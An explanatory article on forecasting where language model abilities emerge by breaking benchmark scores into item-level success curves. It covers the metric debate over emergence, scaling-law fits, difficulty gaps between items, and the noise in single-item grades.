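# Forecasting where language model abilities emerge by splitting benchmarks into items of different difficulty

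## What emergence is and why one curve per benchmark can miss it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including history and law, and GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems. Each question is called an *item*. Developers usually report *accuracy*, the share of items a model answers correctly. The accuracy expected from guessing is the benchmark's *chance level*, which is 25% for four-option questions and near zero when the model must write out a number.

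Large training runs are expensive, so the people paying for them want to know the model's scores beforehand, as do people worried about what the model might be able to do. Forecasts usually start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) times the number of training tokens. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this estimate. Models differ in compute by factors of thousands or more, so plots show it on a log scale, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor.

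Accuracy discards most of what a model computes. On a multiple-choice item, the model assigns each option a probability as a continuation of the question. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps from these probabilities to the score. The evaluator rescales the options' probabilities to sum to one, takes the most probable option as the model's answer, and scores the item 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose that before rescaling, the correct option has a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong option has 3%, so the item scores 0. A larger model that doubles the correct option's probability to 4% scores 1 if the wrong option stays at 3%, but still 0 if the wrong option rises to 5%.

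### Emergence and the metric argument

Most later work starts from the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the trend in the small models' scores would not have predicted it. On a plot of score against training compute, accuracy stays near chance over a long stretch and then climbs well above it. The *emergence threshold* is the training compute at which the score begins to rise quickly.

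Their examples cover a wide range of scales. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models jumped on the same test at about 10^23. On MMLU, models of roughly 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models of 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. A flat stretch can be misread, as happened with a test called Word in Context. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, later scored above chance with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. Wei and colleagues added that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed, and that better training data, for example, may lower it.

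In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the probability *p* of getting a single token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, and that an item counts as correct only if all *T* tokens of the answer are right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, then

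$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{T},$$

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one. Take an answer of five tokens. As *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, accuracy goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The first series looks like a sudden arrival and the second like steady progress, though the models are the same. (Independence is false for real text, as the three grant, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.)

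"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how performance is measured. On two arithmetic tasks with GPT-3 models, counting wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match turned the jump into a gradual improvement. A larger test set had the same effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on 200 items, but with enough extra items, every model in the family scored above chance. The paper also examined the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified by hand in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact string match and the all-or-nothing grade for multiple choice. On tasks where LaMDA showed a jump under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities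 and the right answer.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the model's loss on the correct answer (the negative logarithm of its probability) improved at small scales where accuracy stayed flat. They also noted that this did not let anyone predict where the threshold would fall. The metric argument is a strong explanation of why the jumps are sharp, but it helps much less with predicting them in terms of accuracy, the measure people care about, because a forecaster with a smooth curve for the probability of the correct answer still has to convert it into accuracy.

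Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed how much the relationship between scores and training compute weakens as log probabilities are converted into accuracy. For each item, they computed the correlation between its score and training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did after that probability was rescaled among the listed options. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlations, and using accuracy weakened them further. The loss occurs because the probability on the wrong options changes with scale differently from item to item. A continuous metric doesn't always remove the jump either. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found one on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA,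 a test of everyday knowledge, with a metric based on probability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) summed up the debate in *Small-Scale Experiments*, writing that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

### Two ways to fit one curve

Most forecasters fit a single curve to the benchmark's average score, an *aggregate fit*. The simplest version goes straight from compute to accuracy through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

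$$\text{Acc}(C) = g + (u - g)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log_{10} C - m)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here *C* is training compute, *g* the floor (usually the chance level), *u* the ceiling, *β* the slope per tenfold increase in compute, and *m* the midpoint, where the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* used sigmoids for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and checked them with *backtests*, fitting the curve to the smaller models only and comparing its extension with the scores of larger models that already exist. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) still use this form in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, but fit it to the upper edge of the scores that models reach at a given compute, rather than to their mean.

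The second method takes a detour through loss, which falls far more regularly with compute than accuracy rises. In the notation of Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, the two steps are

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b.$$

The first formula is a power law with a remainder *E* that no amount of compute removes. The second is another sigmoid, this time a function of loss. Weak models have high loss and chance accuracy, and accuracy rises toward its ceiling as loss falls, so *k* is negative when *a* is positive. To predict a large model's accuracy, one fits both formulas on small models, uses the first to predict the large model's loss, and puts that loss into the second.

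Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for individual benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They used a *scaling ladder*, a series of models trained by one recipe at increasing compute. Its 16 models had 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used about 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion. They measured loss as the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, and let it depend separately on model size and data size. On four of eight benchmarks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points. The average error across all eight was about 4 points.

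Studies disagree on whether predicting accuracy in two steps is better than predicting it in one. Bhagia and colleagues found that one-step predictions were off by more than 30 points on average. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that one step worked better. They rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0, fitted −log(accuracy) as a power law in compute, and got an average relative error of about 2%, against more than 6% for the two-step route on the same models. The choice of formula for the single step probably explains much of the disagreement.

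### Why the fit fails below the threshold

These successes have something in common: the scores had mostly left the chance level before anyone fitted a curve. Krajewski and colleagues dropped every run less than 5 points above chance. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of the target's compute, but they had picked those 17 because at least one model of 154 million parameters already beat chance by 10 points. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of asking for a letter such as A or B, since models manage the letter format only at several billion parameters. All of this is sensible practice. It also leaves out the case that emergence is about. (Even with tasks of all kinds in the pool, Lourie,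 Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases.)

A small calculation illustrates the problem with two benchmarks whose scores each follow a perfect sigmoid from 0 to 100%. Curve A has a slope of 2 per tenfold increase in compute and a midpoint of 10^24 FLOPs. Curve B has a slope of 1.5 and a midpoint of 10^25 FLOPs.

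| Training compute (FLOPs) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 10^21 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10^22 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 10^23 | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| 10^24 | 50% | 18% |
| 10^25 | 88% | 50% |

Both curves equal σ(−6) at 10^21, because A has slope 2 and is three factors of ten below its midpoint, while B has slope 1.5 and is four below. On 1,000 items, a developer expects less than one correct answer from a model at 10^20 and two or three from a model at 10^21, whichever curve is true. A model at 10^22 would get about 18 right on A and 11 on B, with random variation of three or four either way, so even this larger run would give only weak evidence of which curve is true. By 10^24 the curves are 32 percentage points apart.

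Multiple choice makes the curves harder to tell apart. If guessing raises the floor to 25%, the same curves give scores of 26.3% and 25.8% at 10^22. The standard error on 1,000 items is 1.4 points, so a benchmark would need roughly 28,000 items for that 0.5-point gap to equal two standard errors.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a plain sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, using parameter count as the measure of scale. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. They describe the sigmoid as "close to unconstrained" when scores are near zero. A formula with an explicit flat stretch and a takeoff point describes such data better, but flat data alone is not enough to locate the takeoff.

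The two-step route has the same problem. Loss keeps falling below the threshold, so the first step, predicting loss, works well there. The second step, predicting accuracy from loss, needs models whose accuracy has begun to respond to loss, and there are none below the threshold. Bhagia and colleagues added an invented data point, zero loss with 100% accuracy, to keep some of their fits from degenerating. That point fixes the far end of the curve but does little to show where accuracy starts to rise.

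The average score is therefore least informative where a forecaster needs it most, but results on individual items may still be useful. A model that averages 0.25% may have a 0.25% chance of solving each item, or it may reliably solve one item in 400 and never the rest. There is no reason to expect scores to rise in the same way in both cases. Krajewski and colleagues similarly note that accuracy aggregates the scaling behavior of individual examples, so its trend depends on the mix of items, and that sorting items by difficulty might show when to expect a predictable trend. Whether item-level data can produce better forecasts than a curve fitted to the total score depends largely on whether models learn single items gradually or all at once.

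### Threshold, score and ranking

"Predicting an ability" can mean different things, and success at one of them is poor evidence for another.

Snell and colleagues try to predict the threshold at which an ability emerges, which is a separate problem from predicting how high the score climbs afterwards. They model a benchmark score as a flat line that bends upward at some value of the pretraining loss, and they estimate where it bends using only models that have not reached that point. To do this, they finetune these small models (train them further on the task itself) and track how the bend moves with the amount of task data. In some cases, they could locate the bend using models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

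Bhagia and colleagues wanted to predict the *score at one larger scale*, with the error in percentage points. The two curves in the table show how much this can differ from predicting a threshold. Curve A passes 5% at about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOPs and curve B at about 1.1 × 10^23. Someone who mistook one curve for the other would be off by a factor of three on the threshold, which many planners could accept, and by 32 percentage points on the score at 10^24 FLOPs.

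Magnusson and colleagues wanted to rank training recipes by predicting which of two datasets would give the better large model. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes and measured how often small experiments picked the same winner from a pair of datasets as the models with one billion parameters. Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of eight variants of the two-step fit gave better decisions for the same compute. A ranking can be right even if the predicted scores are wrong, because an error that shifts every recipe's score by the same amount doesn't change the order.

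## How a benchmark score adds up from the success curves of its items

The score behind an aggregate fit is an average, and the shape of an average depends on how its parts line up. Give each item *i* its own *item success curve* *p*ᵢ(*C*), the probability that a model trained with compute *C* answers that item correctly. The grade on the item is 1 with probability *p*ᵢ(*C*) and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is *p*ᵢ(*C*). The score on *n* items is the mean of the *n* grades, and the expected value of a mean is the mean of the expected values:

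$$S(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(C).$$

This holds for curves of any shape, and it holds even if a model's mistakes on different items are correlated. (Correlation changes how far a measured score scatters around *S*, but not *S* itself.)

Educational testing has long used the same sum. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, gives an example with a four-item test. An examinee at one ability level has probabilities of 0.73, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62 of answering the items correctly, which add up to an expected score of 2.61. Repeating the sum at every ability level gives a curve for the whole test. Baker notes that this curve sometimes rises, has a small plateau and then rises again, even though each item's curve is a simple S shape.

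At any level of compute, the slope of the benchmark score is the mean of the slopes of its items' success curves. The score therefore can't rise faster than its fastest-improving items, and a sharp jump in the score means that many items improve sharply at nearly the same level of compute. But a gradual rise may come either from items that improve gradually or from items that improve suddenly at different levels of compute.

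### Steps and spread

The second possibility is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose each item has a compute threshold, and models below it always fail the item while models at or above it always succeed. Every *p*ᵢ(*C*) is then 0 or 1, and *S*(*C*) is the share of items whose threshold is at or below *C*, which is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. If 1,000 thresholds are spread evenly between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOPs on a log scale, each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 items, or 20 percentage points, and the score rises in a straight line on that scale. If 600 of them instead lie between 10^23 and 10^24, the score rises 60 points over that tenfold increase, even though each item's success curve is just as abrupt as before.

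Now let the items be gradual. Suppose that all of them follow a logistic curve of slope *β* per tenfold increase in compute and differ only in their midpoint *m*. If *G* is the distribution of midpoints across the benchmark, the mean over items becomes

$$S(C) = \int \sigma\big(\beta(\log_{10} C - m)\big)\, dG(m).$$

The integral weights the success rate at each difficulty by the share of items there and adds up the results. The variance of the total rise is the variance of the items' midpoints plus π²/(3*β*²), the variance of a single item's curve. With *β* = 3, a single item's curve has a standard deviation of 0.60 factors of ten. If the midpoints have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.37) ≈ 1.17. A logistic curve of that width has a slope of 1.55, so the spread in difficulty makes the total rise about half as steep as a single item's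 curve.

Baker gives students two exercises that show how the spread of item difficulties affects the test curve. In one, ten items with difficulties from −3 to 1.5 on the ability scale give a curve that is nearly straight over most of its range. In the other, ten items with difficulties between −0.8 and 0.8 give a clear S-shaped curve.

### A benchmark with two groups of items

Item difficulties can also cluster, in which case the total score need not follow a sigmoid. For example, a benchmark might have items that all have slope 3, with 30% of the midpoints at 10^21 FLOPs and 70% at 10^24.

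| Training compute (FLOPs) | Success on easy items | Success on hard items | Score | Score if half the hard items had midpoint 10^22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4.7% | below 0.01% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10^21 | 50% | 0.01% | 15% | 15% |
| 10^22 | 95% | 0.25% | 29% | 35% |
| 10^23 | 99.8% | 4.7% | 33% | 60% |
| 10^24 | 100% | 50% | 65% | 82% |
| 10^25 | 100% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

For models up to 10^23, the score looks like a single sigmoid near its ceiling. A least-squares fit to five models from 10^19 to 10^23, with the ceiling left free, estimates a ceiling of about 33%. It therefore predicts that score at both 10^24 and 10^25, where the true scores are 65% and 97%. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the predictions rise to about 54% and 70%, which are still too low, and the curve misses the known scores by up to 6 points. The example has no noise, so all of the error comes from fitting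 one sigmoid to the sum of two.

Scoring the hard items separately makes the coming improvement clear, because their success rate rises nineteenfold between 10^22 and 10^23 while the total gains only 4 points. With 700 hard items, the expected number of correct answers rises from about 2 to about 33. A logistic curve fitted to the exact rates puts the midpoint at 10^24. Estimates from observed counts would vary by chance. If the smaller model got one item right, the estimate would be 7 × 10^23, and if it got four right, 2.5 × 10^24. Such a forecast of the threshold is still useful, but it depends on knowing which items belong together and on their success curves sharing a logistic shape.

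The last column of the table shows the same models on a different benchmark, where half of the hard items have a midpoint of 10^22.5 instead. The plateau disappears, and the score rises by 20 to 25 points at each step from 10^21 to 10^24. Two equal groups with slope 3 produce a visible plateau only if their midpoints are at least a factor of about 7.5 apart in compute. If they are closer, the sum is a single S-curve that doesn't reveal the two groups.

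### Why the total does not reveal the mixture

Different mixtures of items can give exactly the same total score. Suppose a benchmark's score follows a sigmoid with slope 1.5 and midpoint 10^25 FLOPs, so that a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs scores 4.7%. The benchmark could consist of 1,000 identical items that each follow that sigmoid, or of 1,000 step items whose thresholds have that sigmoid as their cumulative distribution. Both versions have the same expected score at every level of compute, so testing more models would not tell them apart.

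Repeated answers to each item would distinguish the identical items from the step items. If the 10^23 model answers every item 20 times, it gets at least one correct answer on about 62% of the identical items. On the step items, it answers the same 4.7% correctly every time and never answers the rest correctly. Many mixtures between these extremes, with partly spread midpoints and moderately steep items, give the same total.

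Psychologists ran into this problem with learning curves averaged over people or animals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, cites the psychologist Estes's warning that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. If learners discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group average rises gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning experiments in neuroscience, notes that researchers raised the same concern as early as the 1930s, and argues that averaging has hidden how quickly many animals go from naive to expert. The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, where the average is over questions instead of learners.

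Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected data that can separate such mixtures. They had six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, answer each item of six benchmarks 20 times, and ordered the models by their overall performance on each benchmark. For each item they then fitted a curve that could rise or stay level but not fall. They recorded where in the ordering half of the item's gain had occurred and how much of the ordering the middle half of the gain spanned. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the gains came earlier on average than on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or PopQA, which asks for short factual answers. On PopQA, 62% of the items had a flat curve, so the results from the six models could not locate a transition for those items. In general, item data can show that a low total conceals a steadily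 improving group of items, but if every available model always fails an item, accuracy alone gives little indication of when a model will solve it.

### How real benchmarks spread their difficulty

Researchers can estimate the distribution of difficulty. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives every item in six datasets a continuous difficulty score. The scores are based on records of human performance for three of the datasets, including chess puzzles and competition mathematics, and on results from thousands of language models on a public leaderboard for the other three. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that some benchmarks have items of nearly uniform difficulty, while others have a much wider range.

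The fullest treatment is by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place each item at a difficulty *z* between 0 and 1 and write *s*(*z*) for a model's expected success on items of that difficulty. The benchmark score is then

$$S_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i) = \int s(z)\, d\nu_B(z),$$

where *ν*_B, the "empirical measure" of the title, puts a weight of 1/*n* at the difficulty of each item. This is the earlier integral with difficulty in place of compute on the axis, and it treats items of equal difficulty as interchangeable.

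They first use it to measure how far a benchmark's weighting departs from the weighting its users care about. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the items' weight must move along the difficulty axis to turn one distribution into the other. If the difference between two models changes by at most *L* per unit of difficulty, the difference in their benchmark scores can be off by at most *L* times that distance. When a benchmark has no stated purpose, they use an even spread of weight across difficulties as the reference. They prove that only this weighting preserves the average difference between two models in the worst case, when nobody knows at which difficulties the models differ.

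The second quantity is the *maximum gap*, the longest stretch of the difficulty axis that contains no item. Suppose training raises a model's success by at least *a* throughout a difficulty interval of width *w*, and we use a statistical test with false-alarm rate *α* to detect the improvement. If *w* is no larger than the maximum gap, then in the worst case no such test detects the improvement more often than *α*, however many times the model answers each item. If *w* is larger, the chance of detecting it approaches 1 as the number of answers per item grows.

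If an improvement falls within a range of difficulty that has no items, the success rate on every item can stay the same, so the answers can't reveal it. An interval wider than every gap between items must contain at least one item, and enough repeated answers to that item will reveal the change. The test in the proof compares the two models item by item and takes the largest difference, because averaging over *n* items would shrink a gain of *a* on a single item to *a*/*n*. The worst case is rather artificial, since success has to improve inside the gap and stay exactly the same just outside it. A real improvement would probably raise success on neighboring items too.

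To apply this, Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties on 25 benchmarks with an item response model, a statistical model that predicts success from a language model's ability and an item's difficulty. They ran 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters on 21 of the benchmarks. The other four consist of agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, and for these they used published results for 15 to 66 proprietary models. They then rescaled the difficulties on each benchmark to run from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest. Ten of the 25 benchmarks departed from an even spread by at least 0.10. Eight had a maximum gap between neighboring items of at least 0.10, and on nine the five largest gaps together covered at least 30% of the scale.

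Chance can explain some gaps of this size. If 30 items are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the largest gap averages about 0.14. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME have 30 items each, and their largest gaps are 0.18, 0.16 and 0.12. Two other benchmarks do have clumps of items, with largest gaps well above what chance would produce. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a gap of 0.165, where chance would give about 0.035. A set of 250 logic puzzles about the order of five objects has a gap of 0.128, where chance would give about 0.025.

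The difficulty estimates look stable. Refitting with any one of the 12 models left out gave difficulties that correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher. The endpoints of the scale are less reliable, because a single unusually hard item stretches the scale for all the others. The exact position of an item that every model solves, or that none does, also depends largely on the statistical assumptions.

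Sun and colleagues worry about progress that doesn't show up in a benchmark score and don't discuss emergence, but the identity suggests a connection. Suppose that ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. While a growing model's ability is in a gap between item difficulties, few items are near their midpoints and the score hardly changes. When its ability reaches the dense cluster of items above the gap, its success rate rises on many items at once and the score jumps. The emergence threshold would then depend partly on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to write, as in the two-group example, where new items of middling difficulty removed the plateau. This is an inference, and it requires each item's success curve to rise over a range that is narrow compared with the gap. We also can't yet quantify it for HumanEval or any of the other benchmarks, because the difficulty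 scale comes from a mixed collection of models and has no known conversion into FLOPs.

The same group also tried to close gaps in difficulty by having a language model rewrite existing items to a target difficulty. Adding three new items to each of eight benchmarks shrank the sum of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Researchers could test the inference directly by running the same scaling ladder on the original and filled versions of a benchmark and checking whether the jump is more gradual on the filled one.

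### Items on which better models do worse

In the examples so far, every item becomes easier as models improve. Averaging the item curves doesn't require this, and *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), an early study of image classifiers, showed that it is often false. The paper proposed looking at one test image at a time across many models. Its *accuracy profile* plots the probability that a model classifies that image correctly against the model's accuracy on the whole test set. Putting overall accuracy on the horizontal axis allows comparison of models that improved for different reasons, though in the experiments the improvement came from longer training.

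The images fall into four types: easy, hard, "compatible" and "non-monotone". Even poor models get the easy images right, and even the best models fail the hard ones. On compatible images, success closely follows overall accuracy. On non-monotone images, success falls over some range as overall accuracy rises. One picture of corn cobs looks like a honeycomb at low resolution, and weak classifiers label it a honeycomb with high confidence. Somewhat better classifiers rule out honeycomb but do not yet assign a high probability to corn.

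Kaplun and colleagues considered whether every profile might be a step, with the model suddenly starting to get the image right at some level of overall accuracy, and regarded the compatible images as evidence against this. Their individual plots do show gradual profiles, but their counts of each type are weaker evidence. Unless an image's profile was non-monotone, they assigned the image to the nearest of three templates (always right, always wrong, or equal to the overall accuracy). A perfect step at 50% overall accuracy is closest to the third template, so they would have counted it as compatible.

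The falling profiles are harder to dismiss. The researchers used a separate, stronger model to filter mislabeled and ambiguous images out of a larger collection, then picked 1,000 images with especially non-monotone profiles. As classifiers improved from 60% to 80% accuracy on the standard test set CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these images dropped by roughly 20 points. The researchers selected the images using one network design, but the drop also appeared with another. This shows that such items exist, but not how common they are. Classifiers first trained on a large general image collection had almost no non-monotone profiles.

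Even with broad pretraining, a language model that is better overall can do worse on some items, and this is more common on some benchmarks than on others. Hu and colleagues tested whether each item's success rate fell along their order of models by more than chance would explain, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. On MATH they flagged 4% to 8% of the items, depending on the set of models, which is hardly more than false alarms alone could produce. On GPQA they flagged 48% to 58%. Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast with different models. The model with the better overall score did worse in 25% of item-by-item comparisons on a subset of GPQA, compared with 4% on the 2024 AIME.

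Some items have success curves that go down as well as up, partly because the items are faulty. When Hu and colleagues inspected flagged examples, they found wrong reference answers, duplicate options and a mistake in their own processing of MATH. Differences between model families may also contribute. On GSM8K, they flagged 4% of items with a single family, Qwen2.5, and 28% with a mixture of families. A single difficulty number can't describe an item whose curve both rises and falls. The benchmark score is still the mean of the item curves, but where it is flat, gains on some items may be cancelling losses on others.

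## How noisy is a model's answer to a single item?

An item success curve plots a probability, but testing a model once on an item gives only a 0 or a 1. That grade could have been different with another sampled answer, another wording of the question, a slightly earlier training checkpoint, or another random seed for training. Averaging over a benchmark cancels much of this noise, but a forecaster who works with single items has to deal with all of it.

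Repeating a test helps only with the noise that the repetition varies. Suppose a developer trains a model several times by the same recipe, and run *r* has probability *p*ᵣ of answering the item correctly. If *y* is the grade on one answer from a randomly chosen run, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p_r(1-p_r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r(p_r).$$

The first term comes from sampling answers and the second from differences between runs. A thousand answers from one run give a good estimate of that run's *p*ᵣ but no information about the spread among runs. The same split works with prompts or checkpoints in place of runs.

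### Sampled answers

A language model usually writes an answer by drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so two answers to the same question can differ. To measure this noise, an evaluator keeps the model and prompt fixed, asks *k* times, and records the share of correct answers, which is the item's *pass rate*. If the true pass rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

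$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

With the 20 answers per item that Hu and colleagues collected, the standard error of the measured pass rate is 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50% and about 5 points when it is 5%. If a model fails all 20 times, its true pass rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Low pass rates are the ones that might give early warning of an ability, and they are expensive to compare. Suppose one model solves an item 1% of the time and a larger model 2% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at 5% significance, an evaluator needs this many answers from each model:

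$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.01\times0.99+0.02\times0.98\big)}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

Suppose one model gets an item right 1% of the time and another gets it right 2% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 2,300 answers per model, of which the weaker model would get about 23 right and the stronger one about 46. Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 answers per model, while telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. Repeating the 1% versus 2% comparison for each item of a 1,000-item benchmark would take 2.3 million answers per model.

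Pooling items makes this affordable. If 230 items have an average pass rate of 1% for one model and 2% for the other, ten answers to each item are enough to tell the averages apart. Differences in difficulty within the group only help, because on a fixed set of *n* items the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{nk},$$

where Var(*p*ᵢ) is the spread of the pass rates between items. This is a good statistical reason to forecast from groups of items, though the pooled figure doesn't show which items improved, and sorting items into groups by the same noisy answers makes the lucky ones look easier than they are.

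*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how much sampling noise can remain in a benchmark score even with 32 answers per item. It reports three tests of each of several fixed models. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points on the 30 items of AIME 2024, and 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 items from AMC, another mathematics competition. For a model averaging 33% on AIME, the formula for equally hard items gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The measured value was 0.8, which is consistent with unequal difficulty reducing the noise, although three tests give only a rough estimate.

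Sampling noise also matters when comparing models. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when both models answered the same items, noise from sampling answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of items. Two models that score near 50% on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if an evaluator treats their scores as independent. Comparing the models item by item and averaging many answers to each item lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

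Evaluators can avoid sampling by always taking the most probable token, or by scoring multiple-choice options by their probabilities. The grade is then repeatable, but it is still a single 0 or 1, which doesn't show how close the model came to the other result.

### Wording and format

An evaluator can measure the effect of wording by asking the same item in several forms and comparing the pass rates. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared two forms of a whole benchmark, MMLU. They trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, then tested them once by asking for a letter and once by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts. The average score was 25.9% with letters, barely above chance, and 37.5% with full texts.

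Strong models instead score higher with letters than with full texts. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with full texts. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score with letters jumped at around 800 billion tokens (roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOPs by the usual estimate) and overtook its score with full texts.

A format effect like this moves many items in the same direction, so it is hardly noise in the usual sense, and a larger benchmark doesn't remove it. It can even determine whether a score has an emergence threshold in the range under study. Averaging over formats would mix a curve that rises early with one that rises late, so a forecaster is better off fixing one format and forecasting the score in that format.

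### The seed of the training run

A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting weights and the random order of its data. Measuring how much the seed changes a model's answers requires training the same model several times with different seeds, which few groups can afford for large models.

In an early item-level study, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) asked whether larger models are better on every item or only on average. They used BERT, a family of small language models that researchers fine-tune for classification. Their main test was MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. When they compared one Base model with one Large model, the Large model did worse on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two Base models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed gave different answers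 on about 8% of items, while their accuracies differed by 0.1 points. Most of the Large model's apparent losses could therefore have been due to chance.

To correct for this, they pretrained each of five model sizes with 10 seeds and fine-tuned every pretrained model 5 times, making 50 runs per size. An item's accuracy at a given size is the share of runs that get it right. They counted the items on which the larger size was worse by at least some margin, then estimated how many would pass that margin by luck. For the estimate, they divided the runs into two groups that each contained half of the small models and half of the large ones. Both groups have the same mixture of sizes, so any gap between them is due to chance. In expectation, the true share of items that get worse with size is at least

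$$\hat D(t) - D'(t),$$

where *D̂*(*t*) is the share passing margin *t* in the real comparison and *D*′(*t*) the share passing it between the mixed groups.

Runs that share pretraining are not independent, so the rigorous version combined the five fine-tuning runs of each pretrained model. From Mini, the smallest size, to Large, accuracy fell by 40 points or more on 4.2% of items, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups. Large was therefore truly worse on at least about 4% of items, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. For Large compared with Base, the lower bound was only 1.2%. Wrong or debatable labels were more common among the items that got worse, but Zhong and colleagues judged 66% of the labels they checked among these items to be correct. They also found that, among items with similar accuracy at Medium, those that had improved more from Mini to Medium tended to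 improve more from Medium to Large. This tendency is mild but useful for forecasting.

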